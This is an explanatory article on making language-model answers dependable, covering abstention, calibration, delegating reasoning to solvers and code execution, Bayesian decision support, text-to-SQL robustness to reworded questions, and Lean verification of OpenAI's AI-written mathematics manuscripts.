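Giving a model permission to abstain had mixed results in tests by Madhwal and colleagues. They told GPT-5.1 that it could say "I don't know" and showed it 15 examples, including four with that answer. This method scored well below disagreement-based abstention on Bamboogle (F1 of .43) and FRAMES (.24), but above it on CRAG (.60). The tests changed the model's instructions rather than its training, so they provide little evidence about whether the reform that Kalai and colleagues propose would work.

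### If training improves

Models have become more factual since these experiments, but the published error rates are hard to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of a cheaper model, claims "a significant step up on factuality" in a heading.

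A rate of 4.2% would not mean that the problems in the table above had almost disappeared, because those datasets consist of difficult questions that the model must answer from memory. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had a model with web access look for factual errors. It reported both the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one major error, which can be very different. If 4.2% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 35% of answers with ten claims would contain at least one error.

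Better training would probably reduce the need for methods that make a model abstain when its repeated answers disagree. Asking twice can catch guesses that change between attempts, and these are also the guesses a model has the best chance of learning to withhold. Training may do less about a falsehood that is common in the training text, which a model can repeat confidently however someone asks. Detecting such a falsehood requires a source outside the model.

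A perfectly calibrated model, whose stated confidence matches its accuracy, would still be wrong about one time in ten when it was 90% confident. That may be fine for a quiz, but a hospital would want someone to look up a drug dose. A model that has learned to say when it does not know could complement that check by showing staff when it is needed. It still could not provide the total that a company's overdue customers owe, because that has to be calculated from the company's records.

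## Handing decisions to tools that can be checked

Roth reserves the word "reasoning" for problems such as working out what overdue customers owe, where a system has to pick the right invoices and add them up. According to Appen, his definition requires an answer that someone can derive or prove in a formal system, which is a set of precise statements with fixed rules for getting from one to another. Arithmetic, logic and database query languages are all formal systems. Generating text that ends in the right answer doesn't count as reasoning under this definition.

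He proposes that a language model should interpret the request and write it in a formal language, and a solver should then compute the answer. For the overdue customers, the model would write a query for unpaid invoices past their due date, and the database engine would add up the amounts. He applied the same idea to arithmetic in his 2023 remark about calculators. In the interview, he extends it to planning, constraint satisfaction (finding an arrangement that meets every condition on a list) and formal verification (proving that a program does what its specification requires).

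### What follows from complexity theory

Part of this case is mathematical. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so limiting the length of its output also limits its total computation. Choosing among projects that depend on or exclude each other is an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe no method can solve every case of such a problem quickly. If they are right, some cases will be too hard for any model with a practical limit on its output.

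The same is true of a solver with a time limit, even if it uses shortcuts. Without shortcuts, a program that tests ten million selections per second would test every possible selection from 30 projects in under two minutes, but it would need more than 3,600 years for 60 projects.

The theory is about the hardest cases as problems grow. It doesn't show whether a particular model can handle 30 projects or add up a column of invoices correctly. That has to be tested, and the results can change with each new model.

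### Writing a program and running it

Earlier studies had found that models do better when they write code for a machine to run than when they reason in words. But that comparison changes two things at once, because the model writes code instead of prose and a machine carries out the steps. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng et al., 2026), Roth and three co-authors separated the two by adding a third condition, in which the model writes a program and then works out its output itself.

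They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks and ran each problem three times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers overall and for some groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Model reasons in words | Model works through its own program | Python runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
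| NP-hard problems (6 tasks) | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| Fast sorting, scheduling and similar (5 tasks) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Writing code made almost no difference until a machine ran it. Tong and colleagues explain the size of the gain with a simple equation:

gain from running the program = share of problems where only the machine is right − share where only the model is right

The first share was 33.08% and the second 1.61%, which gives a gain of 31.47 percentage points. When run in Python, 48.84% of the programs gave the right answer, so the models went wrong on about two-thirds of the problems for which they had written a working program. They correctly answered only about 3% of the problems where the program failed.

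The paper also offers a theoretical argument that code is no worse than prose as a way of writing down a solution. It treats any written solution as a core that determines the answer plus incidental details, such as variable names. Prose has the same kinds of detail and many more ways of phrasing things. In a simplified linear model, the expected error is:

error = error from the core + penalty for relying on incidental details

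The core is the same for programs and prose, and the penalty is at least as large for prose because its details vary more. However, the proof assumes that the extra wording in prose carries no useful information, which a skeptic would dispute. The researchers tested this assumption by translating programs back into prose and giving it to the models as a hint. Overall, these hints worked about as well as the models' own reasoning, though they were somewhat worse for Claude Haiku 4.5 in every version of the test.

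The results by task don't follow complexity theory closely. Arithmetic needs few steps, yet running the code added 39 points. Python also solved most of the NP-hard problems, so they were evidently small or easy enough for ordinary programs. The zeros are odd, since Python can sort a list with a single command. The wording or scoring of those tasks may explain them. Arithmetic and the NP-hard problems account for about three-quarters of the total gain.

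The benefit was less clear for stronger models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 43% when reasoning in words and 54% with code execution. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 53% (174 of 330) to 78% (107 of 138), but these percentages apparently leave out runs without a readable answer. If those runs count as failures, Opus scored 50% in words and 31% with code. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much stronger models since.

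### When translation is the hard part

A solver can help only if the model translates the problem correctly. He and Wang (2025), who are not part of Roth's group, examined this in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, partly using zebra puzzles, in which the solver must work out from clues who lives in which house. GPT-4o solved 28% of these puzzles by reasoning in words. It solved 38% when it wrote Python for a constraint solver, and 72% when it was also shown one example of a good translation. The constraint solver was available both with and without the example, so the improvement from 38% to 72% came from better translation.

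Using the solver sharply reduced accuracy on EntailmentBank, a dataset of questions about whether a conclusion follows from statements in ordinary language. GPT-4o answered 82% of the questions correctly when it reasoned in words, but only 27% when it had to write the problem in Prolog, a logic programming language. The translations often left out facts that were assumed but not stated in the text. GPT-4o had no worked example for this test, which may have made the result worse, but many everyday questions depend on such unstated facts.

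### Turning a judgment into a calculation

Some decisions have no formal statement to translate. Whether to build a charging station at a particular site, for example, is partly a matter of judgment, and the available information is usually incomplete. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), including Roth, designed *BIRD* for such decisions. A language model names the relevant factors, and a Bayesian network (a set of linked variables with rules for combining their probabilities) does the calculation.

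The model first writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make it more likely, and then condenses the sentences into factors. These might be traffic (heavy or light), grid connection (near or far) and parking (ample or scarce). The model judges which outcome each value supports, and the system discards irrelevant factors, such as the color of the vehicles.

Each value that favors building starts with a probability of 75%, and each value that counts against it starts with 25%. The network combines the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as follows:

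P(build) = (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ) ÷ [(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ) + (1 − *p*₁) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)]

A site with heavy traffic, a near connection and ample parking gets 0.75³ ÷ (0.75³ + 0.25³), or 96%. If parking is scarce, the result is 75%.

The system then adjusts the starting values. In the experiments, the model rated how likely the outcome was for 128 random combinations of factors, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". If the model rates the site with three favorable values "likely", the system treats this as 80%, so the initial estimate of 96% is too high. Lowering each favorable value to about 61% would produce 80%, but the system looks for the values that best fit all the ratings together.

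Finally, the model reads the description of a real site and decides which values it implies. If the description mentions heavy traffic and a near connection but not parking, the network averages over both possibilities for parking, which gives about 86% with the starting values. Parking is worth asking about, because the answer would move the estimate to 96% or 75%. Crowd workers preferred follow-up questions chosen this way to questions the model wrote directly, by 53% to 33%.

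To test the probabilities, the researchers used 350 pairs of conditions that favored the same outcome. People judged which condition favored it more, or whether the two were equal, while each system estimated a probability for one condition at a time. BIRD matched the human judgments with an F1 of .59. Direct estimates from Llama and GPT models scored between .23 and .31, no better than random guessing at .33. GPT-4 reached .54 when it could see both conditions and pick one, so much of its difficulty was in estimating a probability for a single condition. BIRD still scored .57 with the unadjusted starting values, which means that most of its accuracy came from the factors and the formula.

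The decisions themselves improved less. With Llama 3.1, BIRD beat reasoning in words by 1.5 to 1.7 points on three datasets. With Llama 2, it was 2.4 points better on one dataset and 2.8 and 4.8 points worse on the other two. Agreement about which of two conditions is stronger doesn't mean the probabilities are well calibrated.

The formula also has a weakness, because it treats the factors as independent. If the model lists both "heavy traffic" and "close to a highway exit", the formula may count nearly the same advantage twice, and two probabilities of 75% combine to give 90%. A planner can see both factors on the list and remove one, or replace a probability that looks wrong, but will find it harder to notice a factor the model never listed.

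### Queries that run and answer the wrong question

In tests by Tong and colleagues, about 70% of program failures were wrong answers, and the rest were crashes, syntax errors and timeouts. Unlike a crash, a wrong answer doesn't alert the user that the program has failed, because it looks just like a right one.

Here is a constructed example. An employee asks an AI assistant for the company's revenue in 2025, and the assistant writes this database query:

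```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) FROM invoices
WHERE invoice_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
```

The database returns $41 million, but the employee needs the figure for the company's fiscal year 2025, which ran from July 2024 to June 2025. That figure is $38 million. The database engine adds the invoices correctly and reports no error. Comparing repeated answers, as the abstention methods do, might not help either, because a model that assumes calendar years may do so every time.

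The assumption is visible in the query. An accountant who read it would probably notice the dates at once, but the employee asked in English and may not know SQL, which the query is written in. Oracle's workflow first looks for a previously validated query, which is a sensible response, at least for common questions.

Oracle's Deep Trust architecture, which Loaiza and Colgan announced on October 26, 2026, also places controls outside the model. It covers the software platform, the data, access to the data and application development, and Oracle intends the controls to apply whichever model or agent a customer uses. This broadly resembles the approach Roth recommends. It suits access rules well, because software can determine exactly whether an employee has permission to see a salary. But access rules don't resolve ambiguity in a request, such as which year an employee meant when asking about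 invoices.

### Reworded questions and familiar tests

People can ask for the same figure in many ways, and a dependable system should give the same answer each time. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, took 1,000 questions from Spider, a widely used test of turning English into database queries. For each one, a model used the correct query and the database's layout to write ten new versions of the question.

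Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 66.9% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 62.9% to 42.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model's accuracy fell 28 points on questions whose correct query had to sort its results. The effect was much weaker on two other datasets. On BIRD, a database benchmark unrelated to the Bayesian method, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell about four points on questions that required joining two tables and hardly at all on those that needed only one. On FIBEN, a financial database, there was no clear difference.

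Some of the new versions changed the meaning slightly. One original question was about each continent's ID, name and number of countries, but the new version was "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A model that reasonably left out the ID would fail, so the test probably exaggerates the effect of wording. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a 2026 survey of the field, suggests also using such rewordings as training data, which would make it even more important that they keep the original meaning.

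*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, looked at why older tests are more sensitive to wording. It again had a model write ten versions of each question, then ranked them by how much their grammar differed from the original. On Spider, from 2018, six models lost more than 10 to 15 points on the versions that differed most. The declines were similar but generally weaker on two benchmarks from 2019, and scores changed little on BIRD, from 2023.

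The researchers think the models saw the older questions, or very similar ones, during training. A general weakness with unfamiliar wording should have affected BIRD too. They checked that longer questions had not caused the drop on Spider, and found a similar one when another model wrote the new versions. But they had no access to the training data, and the benchmarks differ in difficulty and style as well as age, so the link to training remains an inference.

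If the explanation is right, the original Spider scores were inflated, and the scores on reworded questions are closer to what a company should expect. *SPENCE* also includes errors that would be easy to miss in practice. Asked for the "unique countries" of singers over 20, a model wrote a query that didn't remove duplicates. The query ran normally but could list the same country several times.

### What AI mathematics adds

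In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the results fell into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems.

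Proving theorems is reasoning even by Roth's strict definition, and here the model did the difficult part. No ordinary solver could have produced proofs for these open problems. The model may have run programs or a proof checker, so the proofs don't clearly show what a model can do alone. They still fit poorly with a division of labor in which the model translates and a solver does the reasoning. Roth's claim that a model alone cannot solve every class of reasoning problem can still be true, but it gives little guidance about which problems to delegate.

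The case for checkers is much stronger. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes Lean as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the degree of verification varied among OpenAI's results, and that the company's notes warned that some of those without formal proofs might contain errors.

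OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That count includes only mistakes found within a day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. Lean catches mistakes like a wrong sign in the middle of an argument.

A checker also makes the model's failure rate less important. When OpenAI released ten earlier results with Lean proofs in August, at a reported cost of under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving. That number is needed to estimate the overall cost or success rate, but it doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct.

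This works because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For the company choosing among 30 projects, a program can quickly confirm that a proposed selection stays within budget and breaks no rules, but showing that no better selection exists may be as hard as solving the original problem.

Lean can also confirm only the theorem someone wrote down. If the formal statement has a wrong sign, a valid proof may prove something other than what the mathematicians wanted, much as the database correctly added up the wrong year's invoices. Mathematicians can usually guard against this by comparing a short statement and its definitions with the published problem, without reading the whole proof. To check the revenue query in the same way, the company would first need a written definition of "revenue in 2025".
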